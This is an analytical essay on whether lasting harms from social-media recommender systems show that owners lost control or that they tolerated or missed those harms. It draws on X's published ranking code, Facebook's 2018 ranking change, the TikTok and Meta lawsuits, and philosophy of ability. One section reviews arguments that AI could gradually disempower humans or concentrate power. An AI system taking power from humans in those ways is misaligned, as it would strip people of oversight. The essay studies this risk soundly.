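# Telling What Platform Owners Tolerated from What They Could Not Control

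## Why a lasting platform harm does not show that its owner lost control

A recommender system is software that selects and ranks posts, videos or products for a person. Facebook, YouTube, TikTok and X all depend on one. Critics have long blamed these systems for spreading misinformation, rewarding divisive posts and encouraging compulsive use.

A lasting harm from a recommender shows that its owner lost control only if the owner could not have stopped it. "Owner" here means the company together with the people in it who have the authority to change the system or shut it down. People who worry about advanced artificial intelligence sometimes read this history as an early sign that humans are losing control of their machines, because a recommender is a machine-learning system and the harm continued while a company ran it. But a harm can also last because stopping it would cost money, or because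 nobody in charge has noticed it.

### How a feed gets its order

X, formerly Twitter, is the easiest platform to learn from, since it published parts of its code in 2023 and again in 2026. Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, reconstruct the 2023 version. Each time a user opened the feed, the system gathered roughly 1,500 candidate posts, about half from accounts the user followed and the rest from strangers. A fast, crude model thinned the pool. A larger neural network then estimated, for every remaining post, the probability that this particular user would reply to it, repost it, like it, visit the author's profile or react badly to it. The last step turned those estimates into one score:

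S = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

Each p is the predicted probability of one action, and each w is a weight, the number of points that action is worth. Posts with higher scores appear higher up. This method, called engagement ranking, orders content by the predicted chance that a user will click, watch, comment or share.

The 2026 version makes its predictions with a transformer, the kind of neural network behind chatbots. X's documentation still describes the same basic design, with two pools of candidates, predicted actions, a weighted score and filters. Other platforms are fairly similar. According to Arvind Narayanan's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (2023), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Facebook also uses a weighted sum, while YouTube ranks mainly by predicted watch time.

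The network learns the probabilities from past behavior, while people choose the weights, which Li and Gao call a judgment by the platform about what each reaction is worth. In August 2026, X's published code gave about 20 points for copying a post's link, 5 for a reply and 0.5 for a like (Hutchinson, 2026, *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies*). In 2023, a reply earned 13.5 points.

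In this example, three posts compete for the top of one user's feed. The probabilities below are invented, and much higher than real ones, but only their relative sizes affect the order. The like and link weights stay at their August 2026 values, and only the reply weight changes.

| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Chance of a copied link | Score, reply = 13.5 | Score, reply = 5 | Score, reply = 1 |
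|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holiday photo | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.002 | 0.46 | 0.29 | 0.21 |
| Political jibe | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.002 | 1.17 | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| Repair guide | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.012 | 0.44 | 0.35 | 0.31 |

With a weight of 13.5, the jibe ranks first, the photo second and the guide third. With a weight of 5, the jibe still ranks first, but the guide moves above the photo. With a weight of 1, the jibe ranks last. The users, posts and predictions are the same in all three columns.

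### What the owner can change

The reply weight is one of many levers along the pipeline, meaning things the owner can change to alter the system's behavior. The owner decides which posts enter the pool and what the model tries to predict. Narayanan recounts that YouTube optimized for clicks until 2012, then switched to watch time after clickbait thumbnails became widespread. The owner can also replace the scoring rule, filter posts out, or demote them, which means showing them to fewer people without deleting them. Demotion can have a surprisingly large effect. In a simulation by Narayanan, cutting the chance that users saw a post by 10 percent hardly changed its reach, but cutting it by 20 percent shrank its reach tenfold. Outside the code, the owner sets the budget for moderators and engineers, designs the buttons, and can turn off ranking and show a chronological feed instead.

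Owners often use these levers. Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, one user's running commentary on X's public code, recorded five values for the penalty on a predicted "not interested" click between August and early December 2026, from -43.2 to -55.72. In October Elon Musk, who controls X, personally announced two changes to the ranking, as Tom's Guide reported in *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm*. An owner can also give up levers. With its January 2026 release, X stated that it had removed "every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics", as quoted in PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*. That left more of the ranking to the learned model and less to rules that an engineer could edit.

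Owners may still not get the results they want. Narayanan says that a platform has "almost complete control" over what it recommends, but that engineers have "very little" control over the effects. Both can be true because choosing the order of a feed is easy, but the consequences depend on how millions of users and publishers respond, and publishers in particular adapt to whatever earns them reach. Anyone who claims that an owner "lost control" therefore has to specify what the owner lost control of, because the arguments for and against are quite different for a ranking than for its effect on a country's politics.

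### Two readings of the same history

The best-known argument for seeing a loss of control here is gradual disempowerment, a concept that Kulveit and colleagues introduced in 2025. *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), the version of the argument for the machine-learning conference ICML, describes how humans could permanently lose their influence without the sudden takeover of older AI catastrophe scenarios or any coordinated plan by AI systems. In its account, machines become more competitive than people at labor, decision making, art and even companionship. Institutions hand over one function after another, though no single step looks like a surrender, and anyone who holds back loses ground to rivals. Economies, cultures and states have served human interests partly because they needed human participation, and as that need fades, so does the pressure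 on them to serve people.

Recommenders fit this story rather well. Editors once picked what the public read, and a ranking model now does much of that work, more cheaply and separately for each reader. People then adjust to the model. Narayanan cites research finding that American politicians became less civil because incivility drew more attention, and he argues that platforms weaken journalism and science by rewarding qualities unrelated to accuracy. *Human Empowerment in an AI Society*, a forum essay that builds on Kulveit and colleagues, argues that disempowerment is already happening wherever people lose influence over the systems they take part in. On this view, a harm that persists despite years of public complaint is an early part of a broader disempowerment.

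The reply is that the system's owner still holds the influence that users lost. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of notes that its author labels very rough, accepts that competition could strip most people of power but denies that it would strip everyone. Capital owners would still receive the income if AI did all the work, and officials and executives would still hold their offices if states stopped needing their citizens' labor. The author argues that these people would lose power too only if the AI were misaligned, meaning that it pursued aims its owners did not share. Otherwise, the likelier result is extreme concentration of power among a few humans. The author guesses that the disempowerment of all humans by well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either that concentration or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

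Applied to platforms, the reply would cite the ranking weights. A company that can move a political jibe from first place to last by editing a number has gained power over its users, and Musk's announcements look like the exercise of that power. Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, counts a group of humans using AI to seize power over everyone else as one form of disempowerment, so people's loss of influence is compatible with the owner either keeping or losing control. Marginal Revolution's *Gradual Empowerment?* (2025) identifies the difference, noting that Kulveit and colleagues claim that humans lose power altogether, not that a few rich people will own all the AI. The same post asks when humans were ever in control. That is a fair challenge to claims about civilization as a whole, but it has less force against claims about a company and its own product, because a definite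 party either could or could not have changed the outcome.

Neither side can settle the matter by showing that ranking has large effects. Gauthier, Hodler, Widmer and colleagues randomly assigned 4,965 active X users in the United States to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023. According to Nature Asia's summary, the algorithmic feed raised engagement and moved users' policy priorities in a conservative direction. Switching users from the algorithmic feed back to the chronological one had little effect on their views. This is good evidence that a feed can influence users' politics and that switching it off does not undo that influence. But the results would have been the same whether X's management wanted the shift, did not care about it, or did not know about it.

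### What persistence leaves open

Evidence that a harm lasted has the same weakness. Two companies' feeds could both promote enraging posts for five years for different reasons. Engineers at the first might have built a fix and shelved it because it would reduce usage, while engineers at the second tried everything they could think of and the posts kept rising. Users and outside researchers would see no difference between the feeds. If a profitable harm that the owner leaves alone is about as likely to last five years as a harm that nobody can stop, then neither five years of harm nor a sixth should shift anyone's belief from one explanation toward the other.

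Facebook chose to weaken a fix that worked for one harm, and may have tried and failed to reduce another. According to internal documents that the former employee Frances Haugen leaked, and that Narayanan analyzes, Facebook trained a model in early 2021 to spot posts that users considered "bad for the world". The first version suppressed objectionable content but also made people open the app less often, and Facebook deployed a weaker version. The other case began in 2018, when Facebook's formula started valuing a reshare at 30 times a like. The company realized in 2019 that viral posts were much more likely to contain misinformation, and in 2020 it cut the reshare weight to 1.5 while leaving the weight on comments high. Narayanan suspects that this also backfired, because divisive posts attract comments, though he concedes that nobody outside the company can be sure. Users could not have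 told from their feeds which harm Facebook had tolerated and which it may have failed to control.

Published code is of limited help. *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*, from CSMaP, a research center at New York University, described the 2023 release as heavily redacted and incomplete. The researchers in Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) were also dissatisfied with the later release. Even complete code would leave out the reasons behind it. Mick found a rule in X's code, labeled "negativity", that would cut the score of strangers' posts by 70 percent if the posts drew unusually many reposts or link clicks. X had built the rule but left it switched off. Perhaps it was still being tested, or it failed, or it worked but its drawbacks were too great.

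An owner's failed attempt to reduce a harm proves little either, because the owner may have used the wrong tool. Li and Gao rebuilt X's 2023 ranking in a simulation, calibrated it on posts about the 2024 US election, and tried 2,083 combinations of weights to narrow the gap in exposure between posts linking to low-credibility and high-credibility sources. Of these combinations, 74.3 percent widened the gap. Cutting the reply weight from 13.5 to 5, as X actually did, did not significantly change the gap in the simulation. But a different scoring rule, which holds a post back until its predicted replies and quotes are high enough, cut the low-credibility share of exposure by up to about 8 percent without reducing predicted engagement. X's live system might respond differently, but the simulation shows how an owner could fail for years with one tool while a better one was available.

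Lasting harmful behavior on a platform may be tolerated, uncontrollable or unnoticed. Behavior is tolerated if the owner knew of it and could have stopped or sharply reduced it at a bearable cost, but did not. It is uncontrollable if it would have continued despite a serious attempt by the owner to stop it. It is unnoticed if the owner did not know of it, in which case its persistence does not show that the owner chose to allow it or was unable to stop it.

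A harm can last because a platform's owner tolerates it, does not notice it, or cannot control it. Only the last is direct evidence of lost control, and there are ordinary reasons to expect plenty of the first two. Edelson, in *A New Framework for Understanding Algorithmic Feeds and How to Fix Them*, observes that business models drive the design of feeds and that the safest choice is sometimes not the most profitable one. Narayanan thinks lost profit explains part of the platforms' inaction and their measurement methods explain some of the rest. Platforms test a change by giving it to a random group of users and comparing them with everyone else. If a feed damages an election, both groups are affected, so the comparison shows no difference. An owner who relies on such tests can miss this kind of harm for years.

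Sorting a real case therefore takes evidence from inside the company, gathered in a particular order. An investigator should first state the question and define inability, so that the details of the case don't influence the standard. The next step is to find out what the owner knew, since an owner cannot tolerate a harm it has not noticed. The investigator should then estimate what a fix would have cost, because a known harm with a cheap fix suggests that the owner chose to tolerate it. Changes in incentives, such as a new law or an advertiser boycott, can help check that estimate. If the harm shrinks soon after it becomes expensive, the owner probably had the means to reduce it all along. The investigator should next examine failed attempts to stop the harm, including how hard the owner tried and what methods it used. Competition comes after that, since an owner may be able to stop a harm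 but lose too much to rivals by doing so. After these steps, the investigator can combine the evidence into a judgment and use the sorted cases to forecast how well owners will control AI agents, which are systems that take many steps toward a goal with little human direction at each one.

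## Stating what would count as inability

A hypothetical video company has $10 billion in yearly revenue, and its feed keeps recommending fraudulent investment schemes. Videos promoting these schemes made up about 2 percent of its recommendations at the start of 2023 and about the same share at the end of 2024. Before an investigator can say whether the company was unable to stop this, they must specify the behavior, the owner, the period, and how much improvement would have been enough.

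### Choices to make before looking at the evidence

The behavior should be measurable. "The scam problem" could mean the share of recommendations that go to scams or the money that users lose to them. A platform owner might halve the share without halving the losses, because fraudsters can move to email. The description should also name a particular change. The philosopher Anthony Kenny observed that a person with a pack of cards can fulfill a request for a card that is either red or black, but not a request for a red one. Similarly, an owner can always change what its feed recommends, but may be unable to produce the change it wants.

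Whether the owner was able to act may depend on whether "the owner" means an engineer, an executive or the whole company. Suppose an engineer knows how to filter out the scams, but a vice president would veto the filter. According to the philosopher Randolph Clarke, using a capacity is not up to a person if something would stop them when they tried, and neither the obstacle nor its effect is up to them. This applies to the engineer but not to the company, because the veto is one of the company's own decisions. An engineer who honestly says "we couldn't fix it" may therefore be right about the team but wrong about the company.

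The period matters because many fixes take time. A company that cannot train a new filter in a week may be able to do so in a year.

The standard of success can by itself determine whether an owner counts as unable to control a feed. Some scams get past any filter, so almost every owner is unable if only complete elimination counts. But any owner can end a feed's bad behavior by shutting it down, so if cost does not matter, no owner is unable. A usable standard specifies how much reduction is required and limits the cost. Leaving cost aside for now, the investigator might write: "Between January 2023 and December 2024, could the company have cut the share of recommendations going to investment scams from 2 percent to 1 percent or less?"

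### Would it have stopped if the owner had tried?

Philosophers have a simple test for questions like this, which they call the conditional analysis of ability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) gives it in this form:

S has the ability to A if and only if S would A if S tried to A.

A platform owner was unable to control a behavior if a serious attempt would not have stopped it or reduced it by the stated amount. A serious attempt is one with enough money, staff, authority and time that its failure would be evidence of inability. If such an attempt would have succeeded, the behavior lasted because the owner did not make one.

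A single failure does not settle whether someone has an ability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a good golfer who misses an easy putt but presumably still has the ability to make putts like it. A single success doesn't settle it either, since Kenny's hopeless darts player hits the bullseye once in a lifetime by luck. To handle both cases, the philosopher Romy Jaster proposes, in simplified form, that an agent has an ability if she succeeds in a high enough proportion of the relevant possible situations in which she intends to act. By that measure, neither one failed filter nor a drop in scams after the police arrest a gang settles whether the video company is able to reduce scams.

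The simple test also leaves open what the owner would have tried. *Agentive Modals* (Mandelkern, Schultheis and Boylan, 2016) proposes a repair. On this account, John can swim across a river if there is some "practically available" action such that, if he tries to do it, he swims across. This matters for platforms because an owner can try the wrong change, as Li and Gao's simulation of X illustrated. An owner who would have tried only the ranking weights, when a new scoring rule would have worked, could fail the simple test and still pass the repaired one.

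According to the encyclopedia, however, Mandelkern and colleagues do not explain a lever's availability independently of ability. Stemplowska (2016), in *Feasibility*, supplies part of an explanation by requiring that agents know how to perform an action before it counts as feasible for them. For a company with a research staff, it seems reasonable to count as available any fix that a serious search would probably have found during the period. The invention of a method in 2026 would not show that the video company could have used it in 2023, unless the company could have invented it itself.

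### Having the skill and having the means

People often disagree about an owner's ability because they have different kinds of ability in mind. A trained tennis player who stands at the service line with a ball and a racquet has what philosophers call the specific ability to serve, because she knows how and nothing prevents her from serving. She has only the general ability when she is miles from any court and without a racquet, because she still knows how to serve but can't do it there.

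Suppose the video company employs excellent machine-learning engineers but has no labeled examples of scams in Portuguese and no staff who read the language. Critics may say that with such engineers, the company could have fixed its Portuguese feed. The company may reply that it lacked the data and staff to build a filter. Both can be right, because the company had the general ability to build filters but not the specific ability to build this one.

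The conditional test should concern specific ability over the stated period, because general ability that an owner could not use in time would not have stopped anything. The result therefore depends heavily on the length of the period. If hiring readers and labeling videos takes eight months, the company lacked the specific ability to halve Portuguese scams in January 2023, but its general ability gave it the specific ability to halve them by December 2024.

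### When an owner cannot bring itself to try

The best-known objection to the conditional test comes from the philosopher Keith Lehrer. In his 1968 example, someone offers him a bowl of candy that contains small red sugar balls. He has a pathological aversion to them, perhaps because they remind him of drops of blood. He would have taken one if he had chosen to, so he counts as able under the test. That seems wrong, because the aversion makes him unable to choose to take one, and he is "utterly unable to touch one".

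A company might similarly argue that a serious attempt might have worked, but that its incentives meant it could never have made one. Its managers earn bonuses for watch time, its shareholders expect growth, and its committees reject any proposal that reduces viewing.

The incentives this defense cites are reasons to refuse, but a person with reasons to refuse can usually still do the thing. Estlund, a political philosopher, gives the example of Bill, who cannot bring himself to take out his garbage. Estlund holds that Bill is still able to take it out and that his deep reluctance does not excuse him. Stemplowska disagrees about how to treat such cases because she thinks nobody can settle what a person is able to do without examining why the person's motivation failed. In her view, an action is feasible, roughly, when the agent knows how to do it and responds appropriately to incentives.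 Someone who would act for a better offer is therefore unwilling rather than unable, though someone who would not respond to any incentive may be unable.

The video company would almost certainly pass Stemplowska's test. If a regulator threatened to fine it $2 billion, or its largest advertisers threatened to leave, its managers would probably approve the filter they had been rejecting. An aversion that disappears when enough money is at stake is unlike the one in Lehrer's example. On either philosopher's view, then, a company that doesn't try because trying is unprofitable still has the ability, and its harm counts as tolerated if the cost was bearable.

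Lehrer's objection has more force when applied to individuals inside the company. A product manager may know that her superiors would remove her before she could finish a fix, and no bonus would change that. The investigator should move up the hierarchy until reaching someone who could have ordered the attempt and made it last. Most companies have such a person or board, which also distinguishes them from a crowd. Stemplowska considers three billion people who would each touch their noses next Tuesday if each of them tried. By the conditional test this looks feasible, although they have no way to coordinate. A chief executive can instruct thousands of employees, but nobody can instruct a whole industry. This is one reason to treat competitive constraint, where an owner would lose too much to rivals by stopping, as a separate question.

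The objection fully holds in one common situation, where an owner does not know about a behavior and so cannot try to stop it, even if trying would have worked at once. The conditional test alone would class that owner as able, so the investigator should apply it only after establishing what the owner knew.

### How much would it have cost?

Philosophers have considered how cost bears on political feasibility. In *Feasibility as deliberation-worthiness*, Southwood sorts their accounts into several families. On cost-based accounts, an outcome is feasible if it is "achievable without undue costs". Other accounts define feasibility by what is possible in some special sense, by how likely people are to succeed, or by their dispositions to try and succeed. Philosophers also disagree about whether feasibility comes in degrees.

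Platform cases need a cost-based standard, because an owner can nearly always reduce a problem further by giving up more revenue. Suppose the video company had three possible fixes and could have used only one at a time. Demoting suspicious accounts would have cost 0.5 percent of yearly revenue and cut scam recommendations by 20 percent. Retraining the ranking model would have cost 4 percent and cut them by 60 percent. A chronological feed would have cost 12 percent and cut them by 85 percent.

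Let R(L) be the largest reduction that the owner could have achieved without spending more than a limit L, and let r be the reduction that the investigator requires. The owner was able to meet the standard at that limit if

R(L) ≥ r

The results for the three fixes are as follows.

| Limit on bearable cost, as a share of revenue | Largest reduction within the limit | Could it have cut scams by 50 percent? | Could it have cut scams by 80 percent? |
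|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20% | No | No |
| 5% | 60% | Yes | No |
| 15% | 85% | Yes | Yes |

The investigator asked whether the company could have halved the share, so the answer depends on the fix that costs 4 percent. With a limit of 1 percent, that fix is unavailable. With a limit of 5 percent, it is available, and the company tolerated the scams if it knew about them. The verdict changes with the limit, even though the company, its engineers and its feed stay the same.

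This is why the investigator has to set the limit before seeing any estimate of the cost. Someone who already knows that the fix cost 4 percent can set the limit at 5 to find that the company tolerated the problem, or at 1 to find that it could not control it, and may do so without noticing. Ordinary usage won't supply the right number. Southwood argues that competent speakers use "feasible" in both value-laden and value-free ways, so consulting their intuitions cannot settle serious disagreements about it. He would replace the existing accounts with one on which feasible actions are those worth deliberating about. An investigator with a real case can take the more modest step of choosing a limit, writing it down, and giving the reason for it.

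The investigator could reasonably base the limit on the owner's own conduct. If the video company had been spending 3 percent of its revenue on fighting music piracy while continuing to grow, it would be hard to argue that 3 percent was unbearable. The investigator should also state what the percentage is a share of. If the company's profit was 20 percent of its revenue, or $2 billion a year, a fix costing $400 million a year would have taken a fifth of that profit. If its profit was 3 percent of revenue, or $300 million, the same fix would have left it with a loss of $100 million.

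When the aim is to learn what owners can control, the cost limit should depend on what the owner could afford, not on the severity of the harm. A limit that rose with severity would make owners look more capable whenever the harm was worse, although their capabilities had not changed. Many people would say that a company should bear a larger cost to prevent deaths than to prevent annoyance, and that is sensible when the aim is to assign blame.

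Even a well-chosen limit is somewhat arbitrary, so the investigator should report the result for several. A harm that the owner could have halved for 0.1 percent of revenue counts as controllable at every limit in the table. The result for the scam case changes between the 1 and 5 percent limits, and readers who disagree about what cost is bearable should be able to see that. The investigator should also report the uncertainty in the cost, because a 5 percent limit does not settle the case if the true cost could be anywhere from 3 to 6 percent.

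### Inability that the owner chose

Suppose that in 2020 the video company's executives rejected a plan to spend three years building a scam-detection system for Portuguese. In early 2023, fraudsters flooded the Portuguese feed. The company then tried seriously to stop them, but without the system it could not halve the scams by the end of 2024, the stated deadline. Yet it seems wrong to group this company with one that had built everything it could and still failed.

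Philosophers handle similar cases with tracing, which follows responsibility back to an earlier choice. Fischer and Tognazzini (2009), in *The Truth about Tracing*, describe Dan, who gets drunk at a party, drives home and hits a pedestrian. His reflexes are by then too poor for him to avoid the accident. He is still responsible, because he controlled whether he got drunk and could be expected to know where it might lead. Tracing therefore requires both control and foresight at the earlier time.

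Foresight is the more disputed requirement. Vargas (2005), in *The Trouble with Tracing*, argued that many apparently good cases for tracing fail it. In one of his cases, Jeff deliberately makes himself rude at fifteen to attract girls. Decades later, as a manager, he lays off employees cruelly. Jeff seems blameworthy, and his rudeness is by then so ingrained that he arguably could not have acted otherwise, but no fifteen-year-old could have foreseen those layoffs. Fischer and Tognazzini doubt that Jeff really lacks control. They also reply that he did not need to be able to foresee the layoffs, only that becoming a jerk would lead him to treat some people badly at some point. Shabo (2014), in *More Trouble with Tracing*, disputes that reply, and the question remains open.

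The reply suggests checking the video company's records from 2020 for a warning that, without the system, it would be unable to remove fraud from the Portuguese feed quickly. The executives could have known this even though they could not have known which gang would arrive or what it would sell. The case for blaming them is strong if a memo warned them, and much weaker if nobody could reasonably have expected fraud in Portuguese at all.

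Some philosophers would place the blame differently. Flummer's *In Defense of Tracing* (2016) attributes to Matt King the view that recklessness or negligence at the earlier time fully explains responsibility in such cases, so tracing is unnecessary. Flummer argues against this view. *Transferred culpability and the problem of voluntary intoxication* (2025) accepts that people can be culpable for a later harm because of what they did earlier, but on the grounds that they caused the harm, not that guilt transfers from one moment to the other. The investigator does not have to choose between these theories, since each directs attention to the earlier decision.

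Chosen inability is present inability that results from the owner's earlier decision not to build the means of control. To identify it, the investigator can repeat the conditional test with an earlier starting date, asking whether the scams would have fallen by half in 2023 and 2024 if the company had seriously tried from 2020 onward. If so, and if the records show that the company decided against building the system, the inability was chosen. If the scams would have continued anyway, the earlier decision made no difference. Historical cases are seldom this clear, because an owner may have declined one tool and lacked several others.

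Unlike blame, a forecast does not depend on what the executives could foresee. Someone who needs to know whether the company can clean up its Portuguese feed this month should treat it as unable, whether or not anyone was at fault. For a longer-term forecast, though, the company's failure in 2024 is poor evidence that owners who invest in control will lose it anyway, because this owner did not invest. It is better evidence that owners sometimes decline to invest, so a forecaster who expects future owners to face similar budgets should expect some of them to end up in the same position.

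### The categories and what would place a case in each

If a serious attempt to control a behavior would have worked, but only at a cost above the limit, the behavior meets neither the definition of tolerated nor that of uncontrollable. Such cases need their own row, and they can move between that row and "tolerated" when the limit changes. Chosen inability is a kind of uncontrollable behavior, but it has a separate row because its history is different.

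| Category | What has to be true | Observation that would place a case here |
|---|---|---|
| Unnoticed | The owner did not know of the behavior during the period. | Internal reports, complaints and messages show that word of the behavior never reached anyone with authority to act. |
| Tolerated | The owner knew, and could have met the standard at a cost within the limit, but did not. | A test shows that a fix met the standard within the limit, and records show that someone with authority knew of the harm and rejected or shelved the fix. |
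| Out of reach on cost | The owner knew and could have met the standard, but only at a cost above the limit. Competitive constraint belongs here when losses to rivals make up most of the cost. | Every fix that met the standard in tests cost more than the limit fixed in advance. |
| Uncontrollable | The behavior would have continued despite a serious attempt to stop it. | The owner made well-funded attempts with several suitable levers, and the behavior stayed above the standard. |
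| Chosen inability | A serious attempt would have failed during the period because the owner had earlier decided not to build the means of control. | Attempts failed for lack of a particular tool, and earlier records show that the owner considered building it in time and declined. |
| Undecided | The evidence fits more than one category. | The owner knew of the behavior, but no one tested a fix, or the estimated cost falls on both sides of the limit. |

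## Finding out what the owner knew and decided

Outsiders usually learn what a company knew about a harm, and how it responded, years later from leaked documents, testimony and court records. An investigator should use these sources to find out whether the company knew about the harm, whether anyone proposed a fix, what the company decided about the fix, and why.

Each of the four needs a date, because an owner who first heard of a harm in its third year did not tolerate it during the first two. Each also needs a name, because a data scientist's discovery becomes the owner's knowledge only when it reaches someone who could order a change.

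Documents often supply only one of the four. New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), a judge's ruling in the state's lawsuit against Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, describes a May 2020 internal presentation about teenagers. One graphic had an arrow from "Fewer Notifications" to "Fewer Sessions" and another from there to "Less Time Spent". Staff evidently understood that cutting notifications would reduce use, but the graphic doesn't show that anyone proposed sending fewer or that anyone refused.

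The kind of document also matters. According to the same ruling, Meta found in internal tests in June 2019 that teenagers made up 26 percent of the people Instagram recommended to "groomers", adults who approach children for sexual purposes. In a chat in October 2020, an employee wrote that the feature People You May Know was responsible for 80 percent of violating connections between adults and minors. An investigator could ask to see the methods behind the first figure, but the second could be a measurement or somebody's guess.

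### Facebook's 2018 ranking change

In January 2018, Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, announced that the News Feed would favor interactions with friends and family over passive viewing of videos and news. Facebook called its new target "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. Most of what outsiders know about the results comes from documents that Frances Haugen disclosed to US regulators, Congress and the press in 2021.

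Facebook also began giving heavy weight to responses other than reshares. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, a Wall Street Journal article by Hagey and Horwitz (2021), reports that a significant comment or message earned 30 times as many points as a like, while a reaction emoji or a reshare without text earned five times as many. Facebook then adjusted the points according to whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers.

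Zuckerberg gave users' well-being as the reason and warned that people would probably spend less time on Facebook. The internal documents contain a second reason, which is that users were interacting less. Metz, a CNN reporter who saw some of the documents, describes charts of falling comments, likes and reshares in 2017, and a plan that the company drew up quickly that December. Time on the platform did fall, as Zuckerberg had predicted, while comments declined more slowly and the number of daily users mostly improved. Both reasons may have been sincere, and finding a business motive in the files does not prove that the public one was false.

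Staff had signs of trouble within months. In surveys that summer, many users said their feeds had got worse. In the fall, Jonah Peretti, chief executive of the publisher BuzzFeed, emailed a top Facebook official to say that the most divisive posts were going viral, which gave publishers a reason to make more of them. Peretti had a stake in the matter, since BuzzFeed's traffic had dropped 13 percent in the first half of the year. But Facebook's own data scientists took up his complaint and wrote of "unhealthy side effects" on politics and news. In April 2019, two company researchers reported that one Polish party's social media team estimated the change had led it to raise its share of negative posts from 50 percent to 80 percent. They heard similar complaints from parties in Spain, Taiwan and India.

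A Facebook employee warned that giving extra weight to "angry" and other emoji reactions could also promote spam, misinformation and clickbait, according to the Haugen documents as reported by the news-industry site Nieman Lab (2021). Facebook's data scientists confirmed the problem in 2019. By then there was public evidence as well. Nieman Lab's *One year in, Facebook's big algorithm change* (2019) reports that the tracking company NewsWhip found the 2018 change had pushed up articles on divisive topics.

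Facebook disputed what this proved. Its spokesman Andy Stone told the Journal that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, some of which had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. This is a fair objection to blaming Facebook for the state of Polish politics, but it does not address the narrower finding that the ranking rewarded angry posts. The parties also had their own reasons to blame an algorithm for their tone. Facebook defended the change as meant to improve people's experience, according to Fox Business' *Facebook defends 2018 algorithm changes, blames 'partisan divisions' on history*. A spokesperson quoted in The Week's *Facebook reportedly gave the angry emoji 5 times as much weight* said that Facebook was working to reduce the reach of content that creates negative experiences, including posts that draw a disproportionate number of angry reactions.

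Staff proposed several fixes, some with more evidence behind them than others. In an April 2019 memo, one data scientist raised the idea of limiting "deep reshares", posts that reach someone who is neither a friend nor a follower of the original poster. Later, colleagues focused on "downstream MSI", a part of the formula that promoted a post if people further along the chain of reshares seemed likely to share or comment on it. They tested reducing this boost for civic and health information, which helped reduce the spread of false content. Facebook adopted the reduction for those two subjects in the spring of 2020. It was also making changes in a few countries, including Ethiopia and Myanmar.

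Anna Stepanov, who led the team on these problems, asked Zuckerberg to extend the fix to other content. In an April 2020 memo, she told colleagues that he was open to testing it but did not think "we could go broad", and that Facebook would not launch it "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact". Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, replied to the Journal that people will exploit any optimization to some extent and the company had a team to limit the damage. In August 2021, Facebook announced that it was expanding tests that put less weight on predicted comments and shares for political content. Backstrom said the drawbacks of relying on engagement for such sensitive subjects had come to outweigh the benefits.

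For the period after April 2020, the documents supply all four elements, and the reason Zuckerberg reportedly gave was lost engagement, not doubt about whether the fix would work. This suggests that Facebook tolerated a harm, but a narrower one than people usually associate with the 2018 change. The tests that Hagey and Horwitz describe measured false content, not anger, so Facebook may have known how to slow some misinformation without knowing how to make political argument calmer. It is also unclear how well the fix would have worked on other subjects, and the account of the meeting comes only from Stepanov.

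The evidence about 2018 is weaker. James Barnes, who left Facebook in 2019, said the platform had grown so complex that the company did not understand how the change might backfire. The article does not establish when the staff's warnings first reached Zuckerberg. An investigator could reasonably call 2018 undecided and the misinformation after April 2020 provisionally tolerated, until someone estimates what Facebook would have lost by making the fix.

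### What lawsuits over young users disclosed

Fourteen state attorneys general investigated TikTok for about two years and obtained internal messages and studies by subpoena. At TikTok's request, they blacked out the confidential parts of the lawsuits they filed in October 2024. Kentucky did this improperly, so anyone could read the blacked-out passages by pasting them into a text document, as MediaPost's *Kentucky AG Leaks TikTok Data About Metrics, Teen Addiction* explained. Allyn (2024), a reporter for the US broadcaster NPR, called the release "a huge mistake".

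Some of these passages concern a tool that showed teenagers a prompt after 60 minutes of use a day, unless their parents chose another limit. In TikTok's test, average use fell from about 108.5 minutes a day to 107, or 1.4 percent. OPB's *States probed TikTok for years* (2024) reports that the company measured the tool's success by whether it improved public trust through media coverage, and that Kentucky says TikTok did not revisit the issue after the test. According to ABC News' *TikTok was aware of risks kids and teens face on its platform*, public trust was the first of three measures of success, and screen time was not among them. Kentucky also alleges that TikTok planned to "revisit the design" if the tool cut teenagers' use by more than 10 percent.

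TikTok responded that the complaint selectively quoted misleading passages and took outdated documents out of context. The 10 percent threshold, for example, needs context, since product teams often set alarms for any large change in usage, and "revisit" need not mean "weaken". But if Kentucky's account is broadly right, the tool's poor result is very weak evidence about TikTok's ability to reduce teenagers' use, because a company that does not count less screen time as success has not seriously tried to reduce it. Anyone who saw only the 1.4 percent figure could have wrongly concluded that TikTok had tried and failed.

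New Mexico's case against Meta produced more direct evidence of what the company knew. Witnesses described an internal report showing that Meta knew by 2018 that autoplay, endless scrolling and low-value notifications were "addictive-like". A presentation from August 2022 reported that 18.3 percent of Instagram's weekly teenage users showed signs of problematic use. Meta's experts countered that studies had not definitively established that social media harms mental health. The judge found their approach too restrictive and concluded that Meta's platforms had contributed substantially to a youth mental health crisis in the state.

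The evidence about fixes was weaker. Arvind Narayanan, whose work on recommenders came up earlier, testified for the state that Meta could give more weight to safety and well-being, ask users more often what they value, and measure results over longer periods. He is well qualified, and his testimony is good evidence that Meta had other options to try. But the New Mexico First Judicial District Court cites no test of how much any of them would have reduced the harm, so his testimony does not establish that a particular fix would have met a standard such as halving the harm.

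### What the juries and judges decided in 2026

Courts ruled against Meta or TikTok at least four times in 2026, and none of the rulings depended on whether the company could technically have stopped a harm.

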